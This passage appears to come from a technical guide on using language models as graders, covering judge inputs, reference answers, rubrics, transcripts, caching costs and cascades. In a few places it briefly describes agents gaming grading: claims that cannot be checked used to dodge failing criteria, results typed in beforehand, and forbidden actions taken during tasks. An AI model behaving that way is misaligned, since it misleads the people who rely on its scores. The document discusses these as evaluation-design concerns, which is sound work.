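Sometimes a judge lacks the information it needs to reach a verdict. For example, a criterion may require that the cited source support the distance stated in the answer, when the judge has only the answer. If the prompt allows only "pass" and "fail", the judge has to guess. A third option, "cannot assess", makes these cases visible. It differs from SimpleQA's "not attempted", which means the tested model gave no answer, and from a middle score, which means the answer is partly right.

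A judge model's stated confidence may be unreliable, so Deng and colleagues used repeated votes instead. They had the judge grade each answer ten times and accepted the majority verdict only if it reached a required share of the votes. Otherwise, the answer would go to a person. The table compares required shares of 55% and 95%, the second of which means all ten votes must agree.

| Labels | Answers graded, 55% | Accuracy, 55% | Answers graded, 95% | Accuracy, 95% |
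|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two | 98.2% | 77.4% | 85.6% | 81.1% |
| Five | 92.8% | 59.3% | 54.0% | 64.1% |

Raising the threshold improved accuracy by only four or five points. With five labels, it sent an extra 39% of the answers to a person, and the figures imply that the judge had graded just over half of those correctly. With two labels, about 19% of the verdicts were wrong even when all ten votes agreed, since repeated voting can reveal inconsistency but not a mistake that the judge makes every time.

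The rubric also needs a rule for scoring "cannot assess" verdicts. Suppose an answer meets seven of ten equally weighted criteria, fails one, and the judge can't assess the other two. The score is 87.5% if those two are excluded, 80% if they earn half marks and 70% if they count as failures. Excluding them is reasonable in a test if the judge lacks the same information for every model. In training, it could reward a model for replacing claims that might fail with claims that nobody can check. Counting them as failures removes that incentive but penalises good answers for information the judge lacked. Important criteria that the judge can't assess should therefore go to a person or to a judge with access to the source.

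## What the judge is shown

A judge can apply a criterion only if it has the evidence the criterion refers to. Each input in the judge's prompt can prevent some errors and cause others.

| Input | Error it can prevent | Error it can cause |
|---|---|---|
| Question | Passing an answer in miles when the task asked for kilometres | Grading against the judge's own solution |
| Reference answer | Passing a plausible wrong answer | Failing a valid answer that the reference doesn't cover |
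| Criteria | Failing an answer for a harmless difference | Failing an answer for lacking an optional detail |
| Source documents | Passing an invented claim | Passing a false claim because a source repeats it |
| The model's reasoning | Passing a lucky guess | Failing a right answer for a mistake the model later corrected |
| Tool calls | Passing work that broke a rule | Failing an unusual but valid route |
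| Final state of the environment | Passing "your flight is booked" when no booking exists | Passing a good result that the agent reached by harmful steps |
| Other files | Failing work because the proof is in another file | Overlooking the one relevant file among many |

The judge most needs to see the question when it sets a condition on the answer. Without the question, a judge can't know whether "about 239,000 miles" is in an acceptable unit. For an agent, the question includes all the instructions the agent was given, since they determine what the judge may fairly require.

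### The official answer and the criteria

Lin (2026), in *Grading Needs a Rubric, Not Intelligence*, tested how much judges depend on the criteria and how much on the official answer. Lin used 24 open-ended questions in eight subjects from three Taiwanese national examinations. Ten required a short answer, ten an essay or written solution, and four a drawing, which the models described in words. GPT-5.6 Sol, an expensive model, read the exam papers once and extracted the questions, official answers and marking criteria.

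GPT-5.6 Luna and Claude Sonnet 5 then wrote answers, each at low, medium and high reasoning effort. Each of these six low-cost configurations graded eight sheets three times: the six sets of answers, an empty sheet and a sheet of official answers. This produced 3,456 verdicts. The empty sheet always scored zero, and the official answers averaged 99% of full marks.

The choice of judge hardly affected scores. Differences between answers accounted for 95.6% of the variation in scores, and differences between judges accounted for 0.2%. Raising Luna's reasoning effort from low to high improved the answers it wrote from 79.0% to 93.4% of full marks, while changing a judge's effort moved the average mark it gave by at most 0.6 points.

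Lin measured reliability with the stricter form of the intraclass correlation (ICC), which is 1 if the judges are interchangeable. It was 0.922 for all six judges and 0.913 for the two cheapest. GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5 also graded every sheet once at each effort level. They agreed with the low-cost judges' consensus about as closely as the low-cost judges themselves did, and the two most expensive judges had an ICC of 0.813. With so few questions, the gap between 0.813 and 0.913 may be chance, but there is no sign that the expensive judges were more reliable.

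The judges didn't seem to favour long answers either. Sonnet's answers were more than twice as long as Luna's but earned almost the same average, 87.5% against 86.8%. Within a question, longer answers tended to score higher, probably because they covered more of what it asked for. Neither family of judges favoured its own answers.

Lin then removed parts of the rubric for twelve of the questions, and the six low-cost judges graded the same answers again.

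| | Criteria and official answer | Official answer only | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reliability (ICC) | 0.880 | 0.888 | 0.628 |
| Change in average score, in points out of 100 | – | +1.6 | +7.4 |
| Spread between the writers' scores, median | 100% | 114% | 68% |

Removing the criteria did not measurably change reliability. When Lin also removed the official answer, the judges gave higher marks and were less consistent. More reasoning brought their marks closer to the original ones.

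The spread covers only the five questions on which the writers' answers clearly differed in quality. A mathematics question and a civics question kept their full spread without guidance, presumably because the judges could work out the answers themselves. Two other questions, where judges could check responses only against the official answer, kept 30% to 36% of theirs.

The ICC is the share of variation in marks that comes from real differences between answers rather than noise, so it can fall either because the judges disagree more or because they give all the answers similar marks. If the noise had stayed the same and the spread had shrunk to 68%, the ICC would have fallen from 0.888 to about 0.79. The further fall to 0.628 suggests that the judges also disagreed more. On six other questions, for which the exam boards had published no marking criteria, the judges disagreed no more than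 usual, but the ICC was only 0.466 because they gave every answer nearly the same mark.

#### How far the result extends

Lin's title uses "rubric" for the criteria and the official answer together. The experiment supports the narrower claim that these judges needed the official answer. Even for that claim, the evidence is thin, because most of the useful information comes from the five questions with a clear spread. Three of the twelve questions also have no official answer, so removing their criteria left the judges with nothing to grade against.

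No person graded the answers, so the ICC shows only that the judges agreed with each other. They could all be wrong in the same way, as the judges Rao and Callison-Burch tested often were. On one of their datasets, ELLIPSE, which contains essays by English learners, picking a correct judge whenever there was one would still have been less accurate than using a human rater.

In *LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad* (2025), human examiners graded language models on a written judgment for a Polish legal exam. They gave 37 points out of 100 to GPT-4.1 and 30 to Claude, while a language model acting as judge gave substantially different marks. The examiners found invented legal provisions and misplaced reasoning in texts that could look professional to a layperson.

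Lin's questions also came from exams that mostly have official answers, which many writing tasks lack. The experiment couldn't show whether the judges can grade prose, because the six writers' essays received almost the same marks whatever guidance the judges had. Either the essays were equally good or the judges couldn't tell them apart.

*RAVEL* (Feng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compared a judge's assessments of writing with people's. The researchers worked backwards from professional texts to instructions that could have produced them. Experts rated language models' answers to 200 of these instructions, and the researchers checked how often the judge, GPT-5.2, preferred the same answer in a pair as the experts did. They also removed the reference text, the rubric or a list of desirable traits from the judge's prompt.

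| Judge's prompt | Filling a gap | Expanding an outline | Revising a draft | Writing from scratch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complete | 88% | 88% | 90% | 92% |
| Without the rubric | 76% | 78% | 74% | 72% |
| Without the traits | 78% | 82% | 78% | 76% |
| Without the reference | 72% | 64% | 64% | 56% |

The reference again mattered most. Without it, the judge's choices on texts written from scratch were little better than chance. But here the rubric mattered too, and removing it lowered the judge's score by 10 to 20 points. One likely reason is that an official exam answer shows which answers are right, while a good essay doesn't show which of its qualities another good essay needs. The two studies also measured different things, since judges without criteria can agree with each other just as well and still agree less with people.

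### When the reference answer misleads

The more a judge relies on the reference, the more the reference's faults matter. Suppose a share *f* of the references are wrong and the judge always follows them. A model whose true pass rate is *s* then scores about *s*(1 − *f*), if it doesn't make the same mistakes as the references. If 5% of the references are wrong, a perfect model scores 95%.

#### Wrong references and the judge's own knowledge

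Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026), in *Judging Against the Reference*, tested whether judges follow a reference that contradicts their own knowledge. They replaced correct references with wrong ones and prepared an answer to match each version. For a question about a goalkeeper, for example, they replaced Gianluigi Buffon with either Jens Lehmann, a plausible alternative, or Joyce John II, a random name. The judge had to grade against the reference in its prompt, so it should pass "Jens Lehmann" if that is the reference.

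The experiment tested thirteen judges on four sets of questions. The table shows results for five of the judges on SciQ, a set of science questions on which most judges did worst. Each cell gives a judge's accuracy with the correct reference, then with the wrong one.

| Judge | Random wrong reference | Plausible wrong reference |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 96.0% → 36.2% | 92.0% → 78.8% |
| Qwen3 30B | 98.6% → 49.3% | 91.7% → 72.6% |
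| Qwen3 30B, with reasoning | 99.0% → 85.2% | 99.2% → 95.7% |
| GPT-4o | 98.5% → 49.8% | 99.1% → 77.1% |
| GPT-5 | 97.6% → 95.3% | 99.4% → 98.1% |

With a wrong reference, a judge that rejected every answer would score 50%, and one that graded purely from its own knowledge would score zero. Judges most often failed by rejecting an answer that matched the reference. The effect almost disappeared when the replacement reference matched the judge's own answer, so the cause was probably the judge's knowledge rather than trouble with the instructions. The effect was also smaller for facts that change quickly, where a judge's knowledge is less firm.

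Changing the prompt helped only partly. With random references on SciQ, GPT-4o's accuracy fell by 48.7 points under the standard prompt, 34.1 points under a more direct instruction, and 66.2 points when it reasoned step by step first.

Larger models weren't consistently better, but GPT-5 lost no more than 2.8 points on any of the four sets. *Task Matters* (2025) found that a GPT-4o judge agreed with people less well than people agreed with each other (a kappa of 0.79 against 0.90), partly because the judge tended to rely on its own knowledge. The paper suggests that stronger models may do this more, but its evidence is how GPT-5.2 responded to conflicting information in other tasks. The GPT-5 results are more direct evidence, because GPT-5 was grading answers.

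Following the reference is the right behaviour in these tests, but it leads to wrong grades when a reference is wrong by accident. If someone typed "384,400 miles" into the Moon reference, a judge that followed it would fail A, which gives the distance correctly in kilometres. A judge that relied on its training instead might pass A, but it might also override a correct reference that is newer than its training data. A safer design is to have the judge grade against the reference and separately flag any reference that seems wrong, so that a person can check it.

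#### Incomplete references and alternative solutions

Lists of accepted answers can have gaps even after expert review. For the Swahili benchmark by Lelièvre and colleagues, one expert reviewed all 150 draft questions. A second expert, a native speaker, then edited ten of the remaining 138, mainly to add missing valid answers.

The opposite fault is a reference that contains more than a good answer needs. *Beyond Case Law* (2026), a benchmark of questions about statutes, compared its judge's grades for GPT-4o's answers with people's grades. The judge wrongly rejected 10.8% of all the answers and wrongly accepted 0.9%, which lowered GPT-4o's score from 72.0% to 62.1%. The judge's false rejection rate *r* was 15% and its false acceptance rate *a* was 3%. It failed some answers that were consistent with the official ones but less specific. Zhang's judges made similar rejections when they treated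 every claim in the reference as a requirement.

For open-ended work, the reference may not be the best answer. Feng and colleagues had experts compare professional texts with language models' versions, without telling them which was which. The experts preferred the model's version in 10.5% of cases, and the researchers made those versions the new references. A judge that treats the reference as the best possible answer can't reward a better one, so its prompt should describe the reference as one example of good work.

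If there is no reference answer, the judge can answer the question first and use its own answer as the reference. *Do Before You Judge* (2025) found that this improved grading when the judge's answer was right but worsened it when the answer was wrong, because the judge could then penalise correct answers. The paper recommends the method only for judges that are accurate in the subject. This fits Lin's result that the judges graded adequately without an official answer on questions they could solve.

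### Source documents

Source documents let a judge check claims that the reference doesn't cover. Anthropic suggests three checks for research agents: whether the sources support the claims, whether the answer includes the key facts, and whether the sources are authoritative. The judge needs the text that the agent retrieved for the first check, a list of the key facts for the second, and information about where each source came from for the third.

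A criterion should specify whether an answer must be true or only supported by its source. If an agent finds a web page that gives the Moon's distance as 300,000 km and repeats that figure, its answer meets the criterion "the cited page supports the stated distance", because the agent used its source honestly. The same answer fails the criterion "the stated distance is within 1% of 384,400 km", because the figure is wrong.

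Documents can also make up for a grader's lack of expertise. In *Beyond Case Law*, two of the researchers graded answers using both the official answer and the relevant legal texts, and agreed with each other at a kappa of 0.88. They consider specialised legal training unnecessary under those conditions. The result doesn't show how much the legal texts added, because the graders always had the official answer too.

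Sources can also show when a reference is out of date. Anthropic notes that the right answer to a research question can change as the material it depends on changes. A judge with only last year's reference would then reject an up-to-date answer, but it could notice the conflict if it also had a source marked with its date.

### Selecting files from a long submission

The work graded in *PaperBench* (Starace, Jaffe and colleagues, 2025) was often too long for a judge to read at once. In each of the benchmark's 20 tasks, an AI agent must reproduce the findings of a different machine-learning paper by writing all the code from scratch. The agent must include a script that runs everything, and the benchmark runs this script on a fresh machine before the judge grades the work.

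For each paper, the researchers and one of the paper's authors wrote a rubric in the form of a tree. The top of the tree is the whole reproduction, and the branches divide it into smaller and smaller parts, ending in pass/fail criteria. There are 8,316 of these criteria across all the papers. The researchers kept dividing until they thought an expert could check each criterion in under 15 minutes.

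Every branch has a weight relative to the branches beside it, and its score is the weighted average of the scores below it. A criterion's share of the total is the product of the shares along its path. If a main branch has three quarters of the weight and contains four equal criteria, each is worth 3/4 × 1/4, or 18.75% of the total, no matter how many criteria the other branches have. This keeps a branch from dominating the total just because it has many criteria. In one rubric, 1,815 of the 1,963 criteria check only that a particular step ran.

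The judge grades one criterion at a time. It always receives the paper, the author's clarifications and some earlier criteria for context. Which files it receives depends on the type of criterion.

| | Is the code right? | Did it run? | Do the results match? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Documentation | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Source code | Yes | Yes | No |
| Script that runs everything | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Log of the run | No | Yes | Yes |
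| Files produced by the run | No | No | Yes |
| Judge's macro F1 (o3-mini) | 0.72 | 0.82 | 0.94 |

If the permitted files fit into the judge's context window with 10,000 tokens to spare, the judge receives them all. Otherwise, it sees a list of file names and ranks them by relevance to the criterion, then receives as many of the top ten files as fit. It could therefore overlook a correct function in a file with an unhelpful name. When grading results, the judge sees only data files that changed after the run began, so it cannot give credit for figures that the agent typed in beforehand.

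To measure the judge's accuracy, the researchers graded partial reproductions of five papers by hand. With o3-mini as the judge, the macro F1 was 0.83, compared with 0.49 for random verdicts, and grading cost about $66 per submission. Using o1 raised the score to 0.84 but cost $830, while GPT-4o scored 0.73 and cost $120. The researchers estimate that an expert would cost $1,200.

The judge was most accurate on the criteria it graded without seeing source code. That may be partly because it had less to read, but comparing results with a paper is also easier than deciding whether a program implements a method correctly.

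Leaving out evidence can also change what a score measures. A cheaper version of PaperBench grades only the code, without running it, and costs about $10 per submission. Using the same scaffold, o1 scored 43.4% on this version and 24.4% on the full one, and the two scores were only weakly correlated (0.48). On the full benchmark, o1 scored 43.3% on the code criteria, 4.5% on whether the code ran and zero on the results, so a judge's approval of code is weak evidence that the code works.

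#### The researchers' remarks on rubric detail

Starace and colleagues suggest that the more reliable a judge is, the less finely a rubric needs to divide the task. In a first test, they merged everything below a certain depth of the rubric tree and had the judge score each merged part from 0 to 1. Merging everything below the third level cut the cost of grading to a tenth and left the total score close to the full tree's.

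The paper tests this on only one submission and also reports unsatisfactory cases. Errors in different branches can cancel out and leave the total unchanged, so a similar total doesn't show that the judge graded each part correctly. The remark is plausible, but this test isn't enough to confirm or refute it.

They also say that many other rubrics for the same papers would be equally valid. Even the original authors' code wouldn't necessarily earn full marks, because it is often incomplete or buggy.

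### The final answer, the transcript and the final state

An agent's final answer is only a claim about what it did. WebArena, a benchmark of tasks on websites, grades shopping tasks by checking the shop's records for the order rather than relying on a confirmation page. Those records show whether the order exists, but a grader also needs the transcript or logs to find out whether the agent broke a rule along the way.

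*Claw-Eval* (Ye, Liu and colleagues, 2026) records three kinds of evidence for 300 agent tasks: the transcript, logs from the services the agent used, and a snapshot of the environment at the end. Its grader combines fixed rules with a language model judge. If a rule detects a forbidden action, the agent scores zero for the task, however well it did the rest.

They compared this grader with a single call to Gemini 3 Flash on more than 2,000 runs by five models. Gemini missed 12 of the 27 safety violations that the full grader found (44%) and 15 of 118 problems with recovering from errors (13%). With only 27 violations, the true share missed could easily be anywhere from 28% to 63%.

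Gemini had the complete transcript, with every tool call, and the source code of the full grader, although Ye and colleagues present this result as evidence against grading without the agent's full sequence of steps. Gemini lacked only the logs and the snapshot. When the researchers added the logs, it missed the same 12 violations and raised two false alarms. The full grader did better because it ran exact checks on the tool calls, while Gemini applied the same rules unreliably and sometimes excused what the agent had done.

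The experiment therefore doesn't measure how much a transcript improves on a final answer. A judge shown only the final answer would have no evidence of a violation that the agent didn't mention, so it needs the transcript to grade such criteria. But the results show that having the evidence isn't enough. Code should check the rules it can, such as a ban on deleting files, so that the judge can concentrate on qualities like clarity.

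*ClawEnvKit* (2026), which generates test environments for agents, splits grading between code and a judge. Code checks the logs, the output and the files, while the judge sees the output and a summary of the logs and grades the output's quality. The judge can contribute at most 55% of the score. The designers wanted fixed rules to decide most of every score, but under this cap the rules may decide as little as 45%.

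#### The model's reasoning

Some graders also assess the reasoning. *ClawTrack* (2026) scores an agent's reasoning at each step on four dimensions, because an agent can reach a good result through poor decisions. Reasoning can also show that a model remembered a solution, as when GPT-5.2 recalled the hidden `edit_only` parameter in a SWE-bench task.

Long reasoning can distract a judge from a short factual answer, so Lelièvre and colleagues remove the reasoning before sending answers to their judges. They describe this as a precaution, not as the result of a test. It is sensible for their questions, which ask only for a particular form or term.

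A model's reasoning often contains ideas it later rejects. The model might first write that the Moon is 300,000 km away, notice the mistake and answer 384,400 km. A judge that reads the reasoning as well as the answer could fail the answer because of the first figure, or pass a wrong answer because the right figure appears somewhere in the reasoning. If the judge's prompt includes the reasoning, it should mark where the final answer begins and state which criteria apply to each part.

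#### Matching the evidence to the criterion

More evidence doesn't always improve grading, as the Claw-Eval test with extra logs showed. PaperBench chooses which files to show the judge for each type of criterion. This approach also works for much smaller tasks, and could apply to the customer who wants a refund.

| Criterion | What the grader needs | Grader |
|---|---|---|
| The customer received the refund | Payment record in the database | Code |
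| The agent verified the customer's identity first | Tool calls in order | Code |
| The explanation agrees with the refund policy | Messages to the customer and the policy text the agent retrieved | Judge |
| The explanation is clear | Conversation with the customer | Judge |

The judge needs the policy text exactly as the agent retrieved it, because the agent may have correctly explained an old version that the retrieval tool returned. It doesn't need the agent's reasoning to grade either criterion.

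## What grading costs

A judge that checks each criterion in a separate call rereads the answer each time. The added cost depends on the length of the answer, the price of repeated text and how much the judge writes.

### Input tokens

Providers charge by the token, which is a word or part of a word. Suppose the judge's instructions take 300 tokens, the question and reference answer 800, the answer 2,000, and each of 20 criteria 60. A single call that covers all the criteria reads

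300 + 800 + 2,000 + 20 × 60 = 4,300 tokens

Twenty separate calls each read the 3,100 shared tokens and one criterion:

20 × (3,100 + 60) = 63,200 tokens

For a short answer, a judge that grades 20 criteria in separate calls reads about 15 times as many tokens as one that grades them all in a single call. If the judge reads an agent's 100,000-token transcript instead, the totals are 2,023,200 tokens for separate calls and 102,300 for a single call, a ratio of almost 20. A compromise is to group the criteria. With four calls of five criteria each, the judge reads 13,600 tokens for the short answer, about three times as many as with a single call.

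### Caching repeated text

Before a model answers, it computes an internal state for every token in the prompt. With prompt caching, the provider stores these states and reuses them when a later prompt begins with the same text. If repeated text costs a tenth of the normal price, the provider charges for all 3,100 shared tokens in the first of the twenty calls and for the equivalent of 310 in each of the other 19. Adding the criteria brings the total to the equivalent of 10,190 tokens, or 2.4 times the total for one call.

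Storing the text usually costs extra. Anthropic's *Prompt caching* and OpenAI both list a price of 1.25 times the normal rate for text that enters the cache, with the shortest storage period on OpenAI's models from GPT-5.6 onwards. This raises the total to 10,965 tokens, or 2.6 times one call. Let *S* be the number of shared tokens, *C* the number of tokens in all the criteria together, *n* the number of calls, *w* the price of storing text and *r* the price of reusing it, both relative to the normal price. Then

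cost relative to one call = (*S*(*w* + (*n* − 1)*r*) + *C*) / (*S* + *C*)

The standard price for reused text is a tenth of the normal input price, but Anthropic charges a twentieth for Claude Opus 5.5 and a fortieth for Claude Fable 5.2, and OpenAI charges a twentieth for GPT-6.2 Astra. The table gives the input cost of twenty calls relative to one.

| Price of reused text | 2,000-token answer | 100,000-token transcript |
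|---|---|---|
| Full price, no caching | 14.7 | 19.8 |
| One tenth | 2.6 | 3.1 |
| One twentieth | 1.9 | 2.2 |
| One fortieth | 1.5 | 1.7 |

To get these savings, the shared text has to come first in the prompt. If the criterion comes before the answer, the prompts differ from that point on, and the answer is billed at full price in every call.

The shared text must also be long enough to qualify. The minimum is 512 tokens on Anthropic's newest models and 1,024 on OpenAI's. Google lists 4,096 for its Gemini models from 3.1 Pro to 3.8 Flash, so the 3,100 shared tokens in the example would be too few. Adding about 1,000 tokens of graded examples to reach that minimum could make the twenty calls much cheaper.

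On Anthropic's models, the stored text becomes available only when the first response begins. Sending all twenty calls at once may therefore incur the storage price twenty times. The total is then 18 times the cost of one call, more than without caching. The program should wait for the first response to begin before sending the other 19 calls. By default, the stored text expires after five minutes without use.

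Claude Haiku 5.5 also costs five times as much per token for prompts over 100,000 tokens, so cutting 2,300 tokens from the transcript would reduce the input cost of the single call from 5.1 cents to 1.0 cent.

### Output tokens

Output tokens typically cost five or six times as much as input tokens, and they include any reasoning the judge does before its verdict. The judge has to reach a verdict on every criterion whether it grades them in one call or many, so output narrows the cost gap between the two.

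In an experiment by Rao and Callison-Burch, GPT-5.6 Luna, a low-cost judge, produced about 170 output tokens per criterion when it graded each criterion in a separate call and 115 when it graded them all together. The costs per graded answer below apply those figures to the example, at Luna's prices of $0.20 per million input tokens and $1.20 per million output tokens.

| | One call | 20 calls, cached | 20 calls, not cached |
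|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000-token answer | $0.0036 | $0.0063 | $0.0167 |
| 100,000-token transcript | $0.023 | $0.068 | $0.41 |

Separate calls with caching cost 1.7 times as much as one call for the short answer and 2.9 times as much for the transcript, where input still makes up most of the cost. In either format, a prompt that asks the judge to write more costs more, as when Zhang's judges listed the reference's claims.

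### The measured cost of separate calls

Rao and Callison-Burch's other low-cost judges were Gemini 3.8 Flash and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash.

Using separate calls took 4.9 times as many requests as using one call per answer, but cost only 1.8 times as much with Luna and Gemini and 1.2 times as much with DeepSeek. The DeepSeek figure is less reliable because an intermediary sent the DeepSeek requests to different providers in the two runs. At DeepSeek's list prices, the ratio would have been about 1.6.

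Grading all the criteria together reduced cost less than it reduced the number of requests, mostly because of output tokens. It cut input tokens by about two thirds but output tokens by only about a third, and output made up more than half of each judge's bill. Caching helped less than it could have because the prompts put the criterion before the answer. Luna's provider reused little more than the fixed instructions, and Gemini reported no reused text.

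Paying for separate calls didn't make the verdicts more accurate overall. Of 27 comparisons (three judges on nine sets of human-graded answers), grading all the criteria together was significantly more accurate in two and significantly less accurate in two. Both gains were on essays by English learners, where Luna improved by 5.9 points and Gemini by 6.1. Luna lost 5.3 points on long answers to everyday questions, and Gemini lost 4.5 on assistant replies. Only the two gains remained significant on every test after correcting for multiple comparisons. However, Huynh and colleagues found a large benefit from separate calls on InfoBench, so it is worth trying both formats on a sample before paying for separate calls.

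### Decision models

Jev, which returns probabilities instead of text, belongs to a class of judges called decision models. These cost less because they read an answer and all its criteria in one request and produce almost no output.

Rao and Callison-Burch began in September 2026 with TypeSafe's decision model, Jev, and later added a second, Perplexity's Decider. Every judge received the same criterion texts. The table gives the total cost and time for the 5,003 verdicts on all nine sets.

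| | Jev | Decider | Luna | Gemini | DeepSeek |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cost, one call per answer | $0.063 | $0.058 | $1.01 | $11.52 | $3.40 |
| Cost, one call per criterion | – | – | $1.84 | $20.59 | $4.18 |
| Time, one call per answer | 29 s | 149 s | 802 s | 1,288 s | 10,026 s |
| Time, one call per criterion | – | – | 859 s | 950 s | 6,298 s |

The language models cost 16 to 357 times as much as a decision model and took 5 to 350 times as long, depending on the judge and the format. The two rows of times aren't comparable, because the runs with separate calls sent more requests in parallel on most sets. A rate limit also accounts for most of the Decider's time.

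The most expensive run in the table cost about $21, so for a small benchmark the choice hardly matters. But in training, a judge may give a million verdicts. At the same average prices, with separate calls for the language models, these would cost about $13 with Jev, $370 with Luna and $4,100 with Gemini.

The accuracy table shows the percentage of verdicts that matched the human label, with separate calls for the language models. The first two sets use pass/fail criteria and the others mostly use rating scales. The last column shows how often one human rater matched the average of the others.

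| Answers | Jev | Decider | Luna | Gemini | DeepSeek | Human rater |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chemistry answers | 81.0 | 80.3 | 77.8 | 76.1 | 79.2 | – |
| Medical replies | 77.1 | 75.4 | 70.4 | 79.6 | 76.4 | – |
| Learners' essays | 13.4 | 47.1 | 14.1 | 29.8 | 15.0 | 51.4 |
| Single turns in a chat | 56.2 | 50.1 | 57.7 | 60.6 | 59.5 | 63.8 |
| Whole chats | 48.6 | 41.1 | 46.7 | 56.9 | 46.9 | 64.9 |
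| Assistant replies | 48.6 | 63.1 | 39.2 | 54.6 | 46.8 | – |
| Long answers | 68.7 | 69.5 | 71.6 | 67.4 | 65.0 | 55.4 |
| Chat replies based on a fact | 62.0 | 60.6 | 62.5 | 65.6 | 58.8 | 61.7 |
| Chat replies based on a persona | 56.4 | 57.8 | 60.6 | 60.6 | 57.8 | 72.6 |

Jev was significantly more accurate than a language model in four of 27 comparisons and significantly less accurate in four. In eight others, the difference was reliably under five points, and the remaining eleven were inconclusive. The Decider was ahead in eight comparisons and behind in five.

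Some of these scores are weak evidence of how well a judge grades. Giving every assistant reply the same ratings would score 60.0%, higher than every judge except the Decider. The Decider's training data included human ratings from the same dataset, possibly for some of the same replies. On the long answers, a rule based only on whether ChatGPT or a Reddit user wrote the answer scored 68.1%. Nearly half of the essay labels were averages halfway between two levels. The researchers rounded these up, so a judge that gave the lower level was counted as wrong.

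The accuracy of decision models also depends on how the question is posed. Jev was 10.5 points more accurate on single chat turns when it estimated an average level than when it picked the most likely one. Adding definitions of "met" and "unmet" raised its accuracy on the chemistry answers by 10.7 points, but similar definitions lowered the Decider's accuracy on the medical replies by 7.6 points.

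Paying more for a language model didn't reliably improve accuracy either. GPT-5.6 Terra cost eight times as much as Luna and was 2.1 points more accurate overall, but only 0.5 points more accurate when the essays were excluded. Gemini 3.1 Pro cost three times as much as Gemini 3.8 Flash and was 1.8 points less accurate, though it is an older model. This agrees with Lin's finding that cheap judges match expensive ones.

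### Cascades

A cascade combines a cheap judge with a more expensive one. The cheap judge grades everything and keeps the verdicts it is confident about. When its confidence is below a chosen threshold, the expensive judge decides instead. If the cheap judge keeps a share *k* of the cases,

cost of the cascade = cost of the cheap judge + (1 − *k*) × cost of the expensive judge

This works only if the cheap judge is less confident when it is wrong. One measure is how often a randomly chosen correct verdict has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one; chance would give 50%. For Jev, the figure was 57% to 70% on six of the seven sets with rating scales. On the essays it was 49%, so Jev's confidence didn't help identify its wrong ratings. The most accurate cascade therefore passed nearly every essay rating to Gemini.

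Rao and Callison-Burch used the recorded verdicts to estimate how cascades starting with Jev would have performed. They chose each threshold on half of the answers and tested it on the other half. On seven of the nine sets, a cascade set up to match the best language model cost less than half as much as that model. On six of those sets, it cost 16% to 48% as much and was 0.2 to 1.8 points less accurate. On the seventh, the chemistry answers, it cost 6.6% as much and was 1.2 points more accurate, because Jev alone was already better than the language models.

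#### Why accuracy hardly improves

A cascade gives the expensive judge's own verdict on every case it passes on, so it can't beat that judge there. Any gain has to come from the cases the cheap judge keeps:

gain over the expensive judge = *k* × (cheap judge's accuracy on the kept cases − expensive judge's accuracy on the same cases)

In one cascade for the assistant replies, Jev kept 301 of 352 ratings and passed the other 51 to Gemini. Those were the right cases to hand over, since Gemini got 43.1% of them right and Jev would have got 13.7%. But on the 301 that Jev kept, Jev was right 54.5% of the time and Gemini 56.1%. The cascade was right 52.8% of the time overall, compared with 54.3% for Gemini alone, and cost about 15% as much.

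A cascade can be more accurate than its expensive judge only if the cheap judge is right and confident on cases the expensive one gets wrong. On each set with a rating scale, the most accurate cascade had at most 14 such cases, because the language models repeated nearly all of Jev's most confident mistakes. They also repeated 86.5% of the Decider's, compared with about half if the errors had been independent.

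The language models gave 36 verdicts on Jev's twelve most confident errors on the medical replies, and 32 of those verdicts repeated Jev's wrong answer, compared with ten expected by chance. Disagreement among human raters can't explain most of these shared errors, because the physicians all agreed on eleven of the twelve.

With low-cost language models as the second judge, no cascade starting with Jev beat the best single judge by more than 2.7 points. That figure is optimistic because the threshold was chosen on the same answers used to measure the gain. Cascades starting with the Decider gained at most 1.7 points, largely because the Decider was the best single judge on six of the nine sets.

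More expensive second judges produced one larger gain, of 3.7 points on the assistant replies. But the best judge in that comparison was weak, and the cheaper Gemini 3.8 Flash would have been more accurate than the cascade.

Combining verdicts by vote has the same problem and costs more, since every judge has to grade every case. The middle verdict of the three low-cost language models was never more accurate than the best single judge. On the essays, it was 12.8 points worse than Gemini alone.

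### Writing and checking the criteria

Paying people to write and check a rubric can cost far more than running the judge. Suppose one expert takes four minutes to write a criterion and another takes two minutes to check it, each at $60 an hour. Twenty criteria then take two hours and cost $120 per question, or $60,000 for a benchmark of 500 questions. Real costs vary widely. Each FrontierCode task took more than 40 hours, which would cost over $2,400 at the same rate, though that time included work on the task itself.

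The writing is a one-time cost, so it spreads over every answer the rubric grades. If writing and checking cost *W* per question, the judge costs *g* per answer, and the rubric grades *m* answers to the question,

cost per graded answer = *W*/*m* + *g*

The table uses the short answer with twenty cached calls, which cost $0.0063 with Luna. The same calls would cost $0.19 with Claude Fable 5.2, one of the most expensive models, if its output were as long as Luna's.

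| Answers graded per question | Writing cost per answer | Total with Luna | Total with Fable 5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $120 | $120.01 | $120.19 |
| 10 | $12 | $12.01 | $12.19 |
| 100 | $1.20 | $1.21 | $1.39 |
| 1,000 | $0.12 | $0.13 | $0.31 |
| 10,000 | $0.012 | $0.018 | $0.20 |

A benchmark that tests 30 models once each grades 30 answers per question, so writing the rubric costs $4 per answer and the choice of judge barely affects the total. Grading costs more than writing the rubric after about 640 answers per question with Fable 5.2, or 19,000 with Luna. Training can reach 640 if the model answers each question hundreds of times. The threshold is lower for long transcripts. At 100,000 tokens each, Fable 5.2 would cost about $1.54 per transcript, and grading would cost more than writing the rubric after 78 transcripts.

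Cutting a rubric from 20 criteria to 10 would save $60 per question in writing costs, but less than a third of a cent per answer in judging costs with Luna. Extra criteria should therefore be worth the experts' time to write. RAND's comparison with human graders suggests that splitting a rubric further doesn't always improve the scores.

General criteria are much cheaper because many questions can share them. If a set of 20 cost $120 to write and served all 500 questions, it would cost 24 cents per question. But in *RubricRAG*'s tests, shared criteria did worse than question-specific ones.

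Having a language model draft the criteria also saves money. If the draft costs a few cents and an expert spends two minutes checking each criterion, the cost falls from $120 to about $40 per question. Skipping the check would save the rest, but rubrics that a model writes from the question alone can mislead the judge.

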